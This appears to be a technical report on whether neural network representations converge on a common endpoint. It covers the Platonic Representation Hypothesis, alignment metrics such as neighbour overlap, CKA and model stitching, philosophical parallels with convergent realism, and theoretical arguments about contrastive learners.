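# Convergence of representations across AI models: a common endpoint or a tendency, and how to tell

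## What representations are, how they are compared, and the claim that they converge

Artificial neural networks, the systems behind image classifiers and chatbots, tend to arrange the same inputs in similar ways internally, even though they start from different random settings and often learn from different data. This is called representational convergence. On some measures, the similarity grows as the networks become larger and more capable. In 2024, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that all sufficiently capable models approach a single representation. Researchers dispute whether models are approaching such a common endpoint or only tend to become more alike.

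### Vectors and the relations among them

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer is made up of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation. The activations of one layer for one input form a list of numbers, or vector, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Formally, a representation is a function $f$ that assigns to every input $x$ a vector $f(x)$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the number of neurons in the layer, called its width. A vector is informative mainly through its position relative to the other vectors. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), a language model's vector for "dog" is fairly close to the vectors for "pet" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses".

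Comparing two networks' vectors for "dog" entry by entry makes no sense. The vectors may have different lengths, and even when they don't, the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons together with all their connections reorders the vector but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) fed the output of one image classifier's early layers into the later layers of another without accounting for this. The hybrid's first guess was wrong on more than 99% of images, compared with 43% for the intact network.

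Reordering the neurons does not change how far apart two inputs lie, and neither does rotating the whole cloud of vectors. Researchers therefore compare networks through the relations that each one sets up among a fixed set of inputs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the paper from the MIT group, collect these relations in a kernel,

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle,$$

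where the angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. For $n$ inputs the kernel is an $n \times n$ table, whatever the width of the network. An alignment score is a number saying how alike two networks' arrangements of the same inputs are, or, as Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University put it to Quanta Magazine, a measure of "the similarity of similarities". The two networks need not even take the same kind of input. If caption $i$ describes picture $i$, a language model's table for the captions has the same shape as a vision model's table for the pictures.

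Comparing two representations requires deciding which differences between them should count. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a similarity score should stay the same when a representation is reordered, rotated or rescaled as a whole, but should change when some directions are stretched more than others. One of its reasons is a theorem about scores that stay the same under every invertible linear transformation, including stretching. Such a score gives the same value to any two representations that have as many independent directions as there are inputs, because a linear map can then carry the inputs into any arrangement. Some real layers have more neurons than the training set has examples, so such a score can be useless in practice.

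### Neighbour overlap

The score behind much of the debate looks only at which inputs lie close together. For each input $i$, let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ other inputs nearest to it in model A, and $N_k^B(i)$ the same for model B. Neighbour overlap, or mKNN (mutual k-nearest neighbours), is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

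It runs from 0 to 1. The order of the neighbours within a list makes no difference, and neither do the distances themselves.

In an invented example, two models each represent an animal by a single number, so the distance between two animals is the difference between their numbers, and $k = 2$.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
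| dog | 0 | 53 | wolf, cat | wolf, cat | 2 |
| wolf | 1 | 55 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| cat | 3 | 50 | wolf, dog | dog, mouse | 1 |
| mouse | 7 | 46 | cat, wolf | cat, dog | 1 |
| jellyfish | 20 | 30 | mouse, cat | mouse, cat | 2 |

No animal has the same number in both models, and model B's numbers run in the opposite direction. Still, the shares are 1, 1, ½, ½ and 1, which average 0.8.

That sounds like more agreement than it is, because with five inputs a good deal of overlap comes from luck. Suppose model B's inputs were shuffled at random. Each of the $k$ neighbours on model A's list would then turn up on model B's list with probability $k/(n-1)$, since B picks $k$ out of the $n-1$ other inputs. The expected number of shared neighbours is $k \cdot k/(n-1)$, and dividing by $k$ gives a chance level of

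$$\frac{k}{n-1}.$$

In the example, the score expected by chance is 2/4, or 0.5, compared with the actual score of 0.8. Huh and colleagues compared vision models using $k = 10$ and 1,000 images, which gives an expected chance score of about 0.01.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove the formula for any two statistically independent representations without tied distances. The formula does not depend on the models' width. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) includes a numerical check. For $k = 50$ and $n = 5{,}000$, the formula gives 0.010002, and the average over 256 random re-pairings of real models' inputs was 0.010004.

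Exceeding this chance level is an easy test to pass, though, because the calculation treats a network's neighbour lists as random draws, and hardly anyone expects two trained networks to be that unrelated. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports overlaps between language models far above chance, but it emphasises their pattern more than their absolute level. In that pattern, layers at similar depths match better than layers at different depths.

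### Centred kernel alignment

The other common score uses every pair of inputs and takes account of how similar they are. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it to the study of neural networks under the name centred kernel alignment (CKA). Write model A's vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ and model B's as the rows of $Y$, and subtract from each column its average. In its most common, linear form,

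$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of neurons, but it equals something more useful: go through all pairs of inputs, multiply model A's kernel entry for the pair by model B's, and add up the products. The denominator scales the result so that it lies between 0 and 1, with 1 for two kernels that are identical up to overall scale.

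When each representation is a single number, linear CKA reduces to the squared correlation, which for the five animals is 0.99. If the mammals in model B are rearranged, with wolf at 46, dog at 50, mouse at 53, cat at 55 and the jellyfish still at 30, neighbour overlap drops to 0.4, which is below chance. CKA drops only to 0.68, because the jellyfish remains far from everything else in both models and that one large gap dominates the sums. Two models can therefore match in broad layout but differ in detail, or the reverse. Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap partly because they doubted that two models need to match on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates.

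CKA also differs from neighbour overlap in that the score expected by chance is not fixed. Gröger and colleagues show that it rises with the models' width relative to the number of inputs, so raw scores need correcting for model size before comparing small models with large ones.

### Matched neurons and stitched networks

Researchers were asking whether separate networks learn the same thing before these scores became popular. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of one image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The four reached almost identical accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers paired each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations correlated with it best. In the first layer, these correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Many neurons had a near-perfect match, but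 some had no close match. Li and colleagues also found that small groups of neurons often covered the same subspace in both networks (the same set of directions, taken together), even though the individual neurons within the groups differed. This is roughly what one would expect if the networks' representations matched up to rotations within small groups of neurons, apart from some neurons that had no counterpart.

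Lenc and Vedaldi had already tried a more practical test, known as model stitching. They joined the early layers of one network, the donor, to the later layers of another through a stitching layer, a simple linear map trained to make the hybrid classify images as well as possible. Early layers were interchangeable and later ones less so. When the join came after the first layer, the error fell from over 99% to 43%, the same as the intact network's. When it came after the fifth layer, the error was 50% if the donor had been trained on the same image collection as the other network, and 65% if it had been trained on photographs of places.

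Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, gave the test a definition. Let $A_{>\ell}$ be the part of network A after layer $\ell$, let $r$ be the representation from the other network, and let $s$ range over a family $\mathcal{S}$ of simple maps. The stitching penalty is

$$\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ r) - \mathcal{L}(A),$$

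the extra loss that A suffers when $r$ replaces its first $\ell$ layers (strictly, the definition uses an infimum). The same paper set out two extreme pictures of training. In the "snowflakes" scenario every successful network has its own internals, incompatible with the rest. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks learn roughly the same representation.

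Experiments by Bansal and colleagues supported the view that successful networks learn similar representations. Image classifiers with the same architecture and different random starts could be stitched at every layer with a penalty close to zero. An untrained network gave a high penalty, especially at later layers, so the stitching layer alone could not explain the low penalties. CKA was less consistent. For one pair of networks, one of which had learned its features without labels, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. Bansal and colleagues point out that this can happen because adding a thousand random, useless coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, whereas a stitching layer can discard them.

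But stitching may be too weak a test of similarity. *Model Stitching* (2023) found that a layer of one network could often stand in for all the proportionally earlier layers of another, although it was expected to match one or two nearby layers at most. A low penalty means that the later layers can recover what they need, but the two networks may still arrange their inputs differently. Anyone claiming convergence therefore has to specify which kind of similarity they mean.

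### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues adopted the Anna Karenina scenario and added a claim about what the shared representation is. They hypothesize that neural networks, trained with different objectives on different data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text), "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They posit a real world, $Z$, behind the data, and treat a photograph and a written description as different projections of it. A statistical model of $Z$ captures the joint distribution of the events that produce the data, meaning which events occur together and how often. The hypothesis is called Platonic after Plato's allegory of the cave, where the training data correspond to the shadows on a wall through which prisoners know the outside world.

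The central hypothesis of "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is that "there is indeed an endpoint to this convergence" and that some principle pushes models toward it. On this account, more data and more tasks require a model to capture more information about $Z$, which brings all models closer to the same point as they scale.

The mathematical argument that Huh and colleagues give holds strictly only if every kind of data preserves all the information about the underlying events, and a sentence about a total solar eclipse does not preserve the experience of watching one. For such cases, they suggest that two models align only up to a cap set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. This claim is much weaker, because two models could then keep different representations however large they grow. Huh and colleagues also limit the claim to systems that have to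 do well at many tasks; a predictor of protein structures and a lane-following car may have little in common.

Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that half the community finds the idea obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong. They disagree partly because "convergence" can be read in several ways. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) proposes a more modest reading that does not rely on a single underlying reality. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the hypothesis is a claim of much stricter agreement than neighbour overlap can establish.

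This matters a good deal for interpretability, the research that tries to work out what a network is doing from its internals. Two of its common tools are the probe, a simple classifier that reads some property of the input off a representation, and the feature dictionary, a list of directions in the vector space with a concept attached to each. Both are tied to one model's coordinates, so neither works on another model unchanged. If two models agree up to a rotation, researchers could fit that rotation on a set of shared inputs and use it to transfer every probe and dictionary entry. A method described in Quanta Magazine, which translates sentence representations from one language model to another, offers some support for this. If models are approaching a common endpoint, the translation should become more exact with each generation, and work on today's models would remain useful. If models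 come to share only their neighbourhoods, a direction that marks some property in one model may have no counterpart in the next, and researchers would have to check their tools on every new model and perhaps rebuild them. The mismatched neurons that Li and colleagues found show a similar problem on a small scale, since a dictionary keyed to single neurons would have failed even between networks that differed only in their random start.

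## What an endpoint would be and what a tendency would be

The claim that AI models are converging can mean at least five things, each stronger than the one before:

1. Alignment scores have risen as models improved.
2. The scores will keep rising.
3. They will rise all the way to full agreement.
4. There is a single representation that all the models approach.
5. That representation is a model of reality.

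None of the first four claims implies the next one. Some of the dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis arises because people treat evidence for a claim near the top of this list as evidence for one near the bottom.

### Why the claims come apart

Similarity that has risen across existing models may stop rising with the next generation. Researchers have questioned whether newer language models still align better with vision models as they become more capable. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that they do, as long as the captions used in the comparison are clean and informative enough. Some possible causes of the past rise may also not last. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often aim, openly or not, for systems that reason as humans do, and that a design's success can depend on how well it suits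 the available hardware. If researchers' aims or the hardware changed, new models might stop becoming more alike.

A score that keeps rising can still level off. If a score goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.65 and 0.675, with each increase half the previous one, it will rise forever but never exceed 0.7. When Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models, neighbour overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences. Gröger and colleagues caution that similarity between representations has no ground-truth scale, and present their results as evidence about convergence rather than proof.

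Models could agree fully on a weak criterion and still not share a common limit. A criterion is a stated test of agreement that specifies what to compare, at what scale, and how much mismatch to allow. For example, two models with identical neighbour lists can still differ in how far apart they place those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore claim convergence only for local neighbourhoods, and call this claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it because models that agree on the full geometry must also agree on neighbourhoods.

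Models can also agree with each other without approaching a limit. If every model of size $s$ sat at position $s$ on a line, models of equal size would match perfectly, but they would not approach any fixed position as size increased. Showing that models share a limit therefore requires a separate argument. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) offers a proof for one type of network under stated conditions. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes that proof.

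Finally, models could share a limit that has little to do with reality. Models that learn from the same internet text may all absorb the same errors. Huh and colleagues distinguish the Anna Karenina scenario, in which models share a representation, from their additional claim that this representation is a model of reality.

### The endpoint reading

The evidence allows two broad readings, which this report calls the endpoint reading and the tendency reading. These names are new here, as are the list of five claims and the two formal statements below.

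The endpoint reading is a statement about a limit. Let $f_{r,s}$ be the representation that a training recipe $r$ produces at point $s$ along some path, such as the number of training examples, the size of the network, the number of tasks or the length of training. Let $d$ measure the gap between two representations on a fixed set of inputs, for instance as 1 minus their neighbour overlap. On the endpoint reading,

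$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(f_{r,s},\, f_{q,t})\big] \to 0 \quad \text{as } s \to \infty \text{ and } t \to \infty$$

for any two recipes $r$ and $q$ in the class that the claim covers. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over random starts and the other chance elements of training.

The two models may be at different points along the path, so a large model must also agree closely with a far larger one. This excludes models that move together without settling, like the ones at position $s$ on the line. On a fixed set of inputs, the condition guarantees that a common limit exists.

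A claim of this kind must specify the path, because one path may lead to agreement where another does not. Two small networks might miss the best representation in different ways and stay different even with more data, whereas two large networks might both reach it. The claim must also specify how the gap $d$ is measured. If $d$ depends only on neighbour overlap, the endpoint applies only to neighbour lists, and the distances may never match.

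The closest published counterpart is a pair of definitions by Shi and colleagues, based on the probability $p_Q$ that two independently trained models satisfy a criterion $Q$. Agreement is "reliable" if $p_Q$ is at least $1-\delta$ for a chosen $\delta$. The criterion is "asymptotically obstructed" if $p_Q$ ends up no higher than a lower threshold, $1-\delta-\eta$, as the training sample grows without limit. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.15$, for example, reliable agreement requires at least 95% of pairs to pass, and obstruction means that no more than 80% pass in the limit. Reliable agreement on one criterion is not enough for an endpoint, because each criterion has a fixed tolerance. An endpoint requires the share of passing pairs to approach 100% at every tolerance, however small.

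### The tendency reading

The tendency reading is a statement about direction. Let $g_n$ be the gap between two models after $n$ steps along the path. On the tendency reading, there is some level $c$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[g_{n+1} \mid g_n] < g_n \quad \text{whenever } g_n > c.$$

In words, whenever the gap is wider than $c$, the next step narrows it on average. The level $c$ need not be zero.

A simple example shows how the two readings differ. Two models start at positions 0 and 10 on a line, and at every step each moves half the remaining distance to its target. In one case, both targets are at 5. In the other, the model that starts at 0 has its target at 4, and the model that starts at 10 has its target at 6.

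| Step | Positions, both targets at 5 | Gap | Positions, targets at 4 and 6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 10 | 10 | 0 and 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.5 and 7.5 | 5 | 2 and 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.75 and 6.25 | 2.5 | 3 and 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.375 and 5.625 | 1.25 | 3.5 and 6.5 | 3 |
| Limit | 5 and 5 | 0 | 4 and 6 | 2 |

The pull is equally real in both cases, since every model halves the distance to its target at every step. If $D$ is the distance between the targets, the gap after $n$ steps is $D + (10 - D)/2^n$, which tends to $D$. Someone who saw only the first few steps would see a shrinking gap either way. A loose enough tolerance would hide the difference altogether. For example, from step 3 onwards, both pairs would meet a criterion that accepts any gap up to 3.

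When models have separate targets, the gap between them can grow instead of shrinking. For example, if two models start at 4.5 and 5.5 and move toward 4 and 6, the gap grows from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75. So evidence that very similar models drift apart would be compatible with a pull that brings dissimilar ones together.

Shi and colleagues describe two ways in which training can lead models to different solutions. A training objective may have many equally good solutions, with each run reaching one of them, or two objectives may each have a different single best solution. The blog essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* (2026) asks whether there are attractors among representations, meaning states or families of states toward which a system naturally evolves. Models could end up in different states within the same family, so even an attractor would not establish a common endpoint.

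In a second form of the tendency reading, the target itself moves. Suppose both models have the same target, but it shifts by 1 after every step because training data and methods change. The gap between the models still shrinks toward 0, from 10 to 5 to 2.5, but neither model stops moving. After enough steps, a model frozen at one point is almost exactly 10 positions behind a model that continued for another 10 steps. If we compared only models of the same generation, they would seem to be converging on an endpoint, but comparing models across generations would show that there isn't one.

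If an endpoint exists, a long-run tendency must exist too, because the gap between models' representations cannot go to zero without shrinking. But the gap could also shrink and level off above zero, so evidence of a tendency alone cannot favour the endpoint reading.

### Does a cap leave an endpoint?

Huh and colleagues hold both positions. Besides the endpoint, they offer a fallback, the cap on alignment between kinds of data that carry different information. A picture can hardly convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example. Models still reach the same representation if the inputs carry enough information and the models have enough capacity. Otherwise the cap applies, and besides capacity it depends on the mutual information between the inputs,

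$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

which is the average number of bits that one input reveals about the other.

Huh and colleagues mention touch, which could convey an object's shape but not its colour. Suppose, for example, that objects come in four shapes and four colours, with all 16 combinations equally likely. A photograph carries 4 bits of information about the object, touch carries 2, and the mutual information between them is 2 bits. A touch model of any size cannot distinguish a red cube from a blue one. If the touch model has one neuron for each shape, and the vision model has one for each shape and one for each colour, the linear CKA between them is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

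This cap depends on more than the mutual information. If the vision model gives colour twice as much weight as shape in its kernel, the CKA falls to 0.45, and if it discards colour, the CKA rises to 1. The inputs share 2 bits in all three cases. Without a way to convert bits into scores, we can't tell how close 0.16 is to the cap. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the cap matters in practice. They point to CLIP, a model trained on images and captions together. Its objective rewards capturing only the information that the two share, but it still does very well on many purely visual tasks.

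Whether the fallback is still an endpoint claim depends on which models it covers. Two vision models trained on similar photographs receive much the same information, so the endpoint claim could still apply to them. But it would be hard to refute unless someone specified in advance how much information and capacity is enough. Otherwise, a defender could blame any remaining difference between the models on a shortage of either.

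For a vision model and a language model, the fallback looks more like the case of separate targets. Each model may settle on a different representation, and how far apart they are depends on what captions leave out and what images cannot show. A cap is also only an upper bound, so the models could stop well short of it. One could still defend a narrower endpoint claim about the information the inputs share. In the example with touch, the vision model's shape neurons match the touch model exactly. CKA misses this match when the colour neurons are included, but a stitching layer could find it by giving those neurons zero weight.

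Huh and colleagues ran a preliminary test of whether information limits alignment. They used a language model to shorten very detailed image captions, then compared the average alignment between vision and language models at each level of detail. More detailed captions gave higher scores. This fits the idea of a cap, as does the finding by Herbst and colleagues that the trend depends on informative captions. In the example with two targets, however, richer captions may just bring the targets closer together, and the test does not show whether the distance between them would ever reach zero.

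### The parallel with convergent realism

Huh and colleagues also relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that science is converging on the truth. The best-known argument for this view is that approximately true theories typically predict well, and mature sciences do predict well, so their theories are probably approximately true.

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, objected that many successful theories have turned out to be false at their core. Nineteenth-century physicists explained reflection, refraction, diffraction and polarisation with an optical aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Augustin Fresnel's version predicted a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow, and experiment confirmed it, but physicists no longer believe the aether exists. Laudan also accused realists of begging the question when they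 argue that realism must be true because it successfully explains the success of science. That argument assumes that success is a sign of truth, which their opponents deny.

Task performance plays the role for neural networks that prediction plays in science, so the counterpart of the aether would be a representation that supports excellent performance without matching the structure of the world. Huh and colleagues accept that this can happen in systems built for a narrow purpose, but rely on a wide range of tasks to rule it out. Aether theory accounted for a wide range of optical phenomena, which is a reason to doubt that breadth is enough. This objection applies to the claim that the common limit is a model of reality, not to the claim that a common limit exists.

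Laudan also complained that realists had never defined approximate truth well enough to show that it leads to success. That complaint has less force here because Huh and colleagues specify which kernel certain models should approach in an idealised world, which gives distance from the endpoint a clear meaning there. For real data, however, nobody knows the true distribution of events, and researchers can measure only how far models are from each other. Laudan criticised the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto for estimating a theory's closeness to the truth from its closeness to the best conceptual systems found so far, since the two need not be related. Likewise, a model's alignment with today's strongest vision model does not directly measure its closeness to reality.

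Laudan's argument has problems too. He guessed that for every successful theory whose central terms refer to real things, there are half a dozen whose terms do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* questions the basis for that ratio and how one would count theories. It also notes that some theories on his list, such as the medicine of the four humours, had nothing like the evidence that supports current science. Laudan did not claim to have refuted realism in principle.

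Some realists reply that only the parts of a false theory that produced its success need to be approximately true. *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (Vickers, 2013) develops this strategy along with new historical challenges to it. Earlier, the mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that the relations expressed in a theory's equations can survive even when its picture of the world is abandoned. For example, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism kept Fresnel's equations for reflected light but gave them a different interpretation. Poincaré concluded that scientists can know the relations between things but not the things themselves.

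Poincaré's view matches the Platonic Representation Hypothesis better than the realism that Laudan attacked does, because a kernel records only relations among inputs. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) draws a similar parallel with structural realism, the modern descendant of Poincaré's view, and argues that if neural networks discover real patterns, we should expect convergence across architectures. But we should also expect convergence if the architectures share biases or the training sets overlap. The philosopher Stathis Psillos defends realism in two steps for much the same reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he first argues that successive theories converge, then argues separately that truth best explains their convergence.

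Philosophers also have something like the tendency reading. William Newton-Smith accepted that humans may never discover a theory that is strictly true, and proposed getting nearer to the truth as an interim goal. But models can get nearer to the truth while moving further from each other. If the truth is at 5, models that move from 0 and 1 to 3 and 7 both get closer to it, but the gap between them grows from 1 to 4. The gap is guaranteed to vanish only if both models' distances from the truth shrink to zero, because it cannot exceed the sum of those distances.

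### From shared structure to a single reality

*The Concept of Representation in ML*, by Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren, argues that observed convergence does not justify a claim about a single underlying reality. Its main argument draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active in response to dogs but also, in poor light, to some horses. It could represent dogs, with occasional errors, or it could represent anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse. Correlations between the state and the world cannot settle which, because they include the responses to horses whether or not those responses are errors.

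Alignment scores measure whether two models treat the same inputs as similar, but they can't establish what either model's states represent. If two models mistake the same horses for dogs, the shared mistake would raise their score.

Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie what a state represents to its function. In some of these theories, only evolution can give a state its function, which would exclude neural networks. They favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which learning and feedback can do so too. On his account, to show that models represent reality, researchers would have to identify the relevant internal states and find out how later parts of the network use them. This resembles the realist strategy of looking for the parts of a theory that produced its success. An alignment score computed over a whole layer does not identify the relevant states.

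Landau and Keren also cite the calibration results of Gröger and colleagues as a practical instance of the disjunction problem. But those results concern the scores that two models would get by chance, and have little bearing on whether a given state represents dogs or horses.

The main argument is sound, but it shows only that alignment evidence is insufficient. The models might still be approaching a representation of reality. As Landau and Keren recognise, the argument also does little to undermine the more modest claim that models approach a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. Huh and colleagues allow this interpretation in a footnote. An "event" in their idealised world can be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning, and the joint distribution of these indices could itself be the Platonic reality. A common limit could then count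 as Platonic even if it contained no information about what caused the observations.

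## Theory: arguments that models share a limit

Huh and colleagues argue for a common endpoint by naming three pressures that should make representations more alike as models grow, and by proving that one idealised kind of model has the same limit for every kind of data. The argument from the three pressures is informal, and each pressure leads to an endpoint only if few enough good solutions exist. Later proofs cover other idealised models, whose representations agree for other reasons.

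### More tasks leave fewer solutions

According to the multitask scaling hypothesis, fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few of those tasks. Each training example and objective adds a constraint, so a model trained on more of them has fewer representations it could learn.

The idea has a precursor in neuroscience. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, proposed the contravariance principle, which holds that the set of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder. For example, many networks can tell two geometric shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 classes. Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. They acknowledge that this definition makes the principle a tautology. They also say they are not claiming that any task has a unique solution.

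A shrinking set need not shrink to one member. If $S_n$ is the set of representations that solve the first $n$ tasks, then

$$S_1 \supseteq S_2 \supseteq S_3 \supseteq \dots,$$

but a new task removes nothing if every remaining representation already solves it. The principle also compares only tasks where one includes the demands of the other. For two models with different lists of tasks, each set could shrink without the two sets coming to overlap.

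Adding tasks cannot by itself bring neighbour overlap to 1 if the answer to each task $i$ is a linear map of the representation, $R_i f(x)$. Replacing $f(x)$ with $Tf(x)$, where $T$ is any invertible matrix, and each $R_i$ with $R_i T^{-1}$ leaves all the answers the same. But $T$ may stretch one direction a hundredfold and so change which inputs are neighbours.

Inside a network there is less freedom, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately between one layer and the next. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, use this to formalize the contravariance principle. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a shift turns one into the other, and strongly aligned if each neuron matches a single neuron in the other network, up to scale. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces negative activations with zero, so each neuron's response has a kink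 at zero. If two networks mixed their neurons differently, the kinks would fall in different places. Layers that are weakly aligned both before and after ReLU is applied must therefore be strongly aligned, at least for neurons whose kinks affect the task.

Suppose a layer has $d$ neurons, and no network of the given design can solve the task well enough with fewer than $m$ such neurons in that layer. Then at least a share $m/d$ of the layer's neurons have a match. With $d = 100$ and $m = 80$, at least 80% do. A second theorem assumes only weak alignment at the last layer. In minimal networks, which have no redundant neurons, strong alignment then spreads back through the earlier layers, except for a vanishingly small set of weight settings.

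These theorems come close to showing that a hard task has only one solution, but they require strong assumptions. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks are minimal and whether training leads them into the exceptional settings. Two networks can also have matching neurons but different distances between their representations. If one network contained fifty copies of a neuron that appeared once in the other, the copies could dominate its kernel and lower CKA. The theorems also concern two solutions to the same task, whereas the Platonic Representation Hypothesis also covers models with different tasks.

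In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), small networks trained on the same task with the same loss ended up with several distinct internal structures. This is evidence that an easy task does not force networks into a single structure, but it is compatible with the claim that harder tasks leave fewer options.

### Larger models and simpler solutions

In their capacity hypothesis, Huh and colleagues suppose that a globally optimal representation exists. Small networks may not be able to express it, but larger ones should learn it, given enough data and good enough optimisation.

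This argument yields a common endpoint only because it assumes one. If several representations are equally good, larger networks can express all of them, and two runs may still reach different ones. The argument also requires different objectives to have similar optima, as Huh and colleagues state. Suppose instead that two objectives have their optima at 4 and 6 on a line, and that small networks can reach only positions from 0 to 4. Small networks trained on either objective end at 4. Networks large enough to reach the whole line end at 4 and 6, so the extra capacity makes them less alike.

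More capacity also gives a model more ways to solve the same task, so Cao and Yamins expect their approach to work best with networks just large enough for the job. Huh and colleagues recognise that a billion-parameter model could detect dogs with a needlessly complicated representation that no other model shares. They respond with the simplicity bias hypothesis, which holds that training tends to find simple solutions and that this tendency grows with model size. The bias comes partly from deliberate measures such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, but some of it arises without them.

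A bias toward simplicity leads models to a common endpoint only if there is a single simplest solution and every network is biased toward the same kind of simplicity. Otherwise, it produces at most a tendency to converge. Two architectures may differ in which functions they can express with few or small weights, so a solution that is simple for one could be complicated for the other.

Some evidence suggests that the usual solution results from training rather than from the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that can be linearly predicted from the activity of earlier networks. The later networks still solved the tasks, but with a different geometry, and some did better than the usual solutions under difficult conditions outside the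 training range. If better solutions lie outside the usual set, requiring higher performance could lead models away from the simplest solution. However, the tasks were simple ones from neuroscience, and harder tasks might rule out more of the alternatives.

### The limit of a contrastive learner

The mathematical argument by Huh and colleagues concerns contrastive learners, which learn to distinguish inputs that occur together from inputs paired at random. They idealise the world as a sequence of events drawn from a finite set. Within each kind of data, such as pictures or captions, each event produces one observation, and no two events produce the same one.

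Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a pair of observations from within a short time window consists of $a$ and $b$, and let $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ be their separate probabilities. Genuine pairs follow $P(a,b)$, and random pairs follow $P(a)P(b)$. If a fraction $q$ of the training pairs are genuine, the odds that a given pair is genuine are

$$\frac{q\,P(a,b)}{(1-q)\,P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

The learner's score for a pair is the inner product of its two vectors. With a standard loss for this kind of classification, the average loss is lowest when the score equals the logarithm of these odds:

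$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \log \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of $a$ and $b$. It is positive if they occur together more often than by chance and negative if less often. The second term is the same for all pairs.

Because observations correspond one to one with events, a picture appears exactly as often as its event, and so does a caption. The probabilities for two pictures therefore equal those for the two events behind them, and so do the probabilities for the matching captions. A picture model and a caption model end up with the same table of PMI values. Their constants may differ, but the constants cancel when we compute squared distances:

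$$\|f(a) - f(b)\|^2 = \langle f(a), f(a)\rangle + \langle f(b), f(b)\rangle - 2\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle.$$

The two models agree on every distance, so their vectors can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. Models of this class therefore have a common endpoint, which they reach as data and optimisation improve.

An invented world has three events, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. The joint probability of each event with itself is 0.20 for $z_1$, 0.20 for $z_2$ and 0.26 for $z_3$. For pairs of different events, the joint probability in each order is 0.10 for $z_1$ and $z_2$, 0.03 for $z_1$ and $z_3$, and 0.04 for $z_2$ and $z_3$. Summing the joint probabilities for each event gives separate probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33. If $z_1$ and $z_3$ were independent, their joint probability would be $0.33 \times 0.33 = 0.1089$, so their PMI is $\ln(0.03/0.1089) \approx -1.29$.

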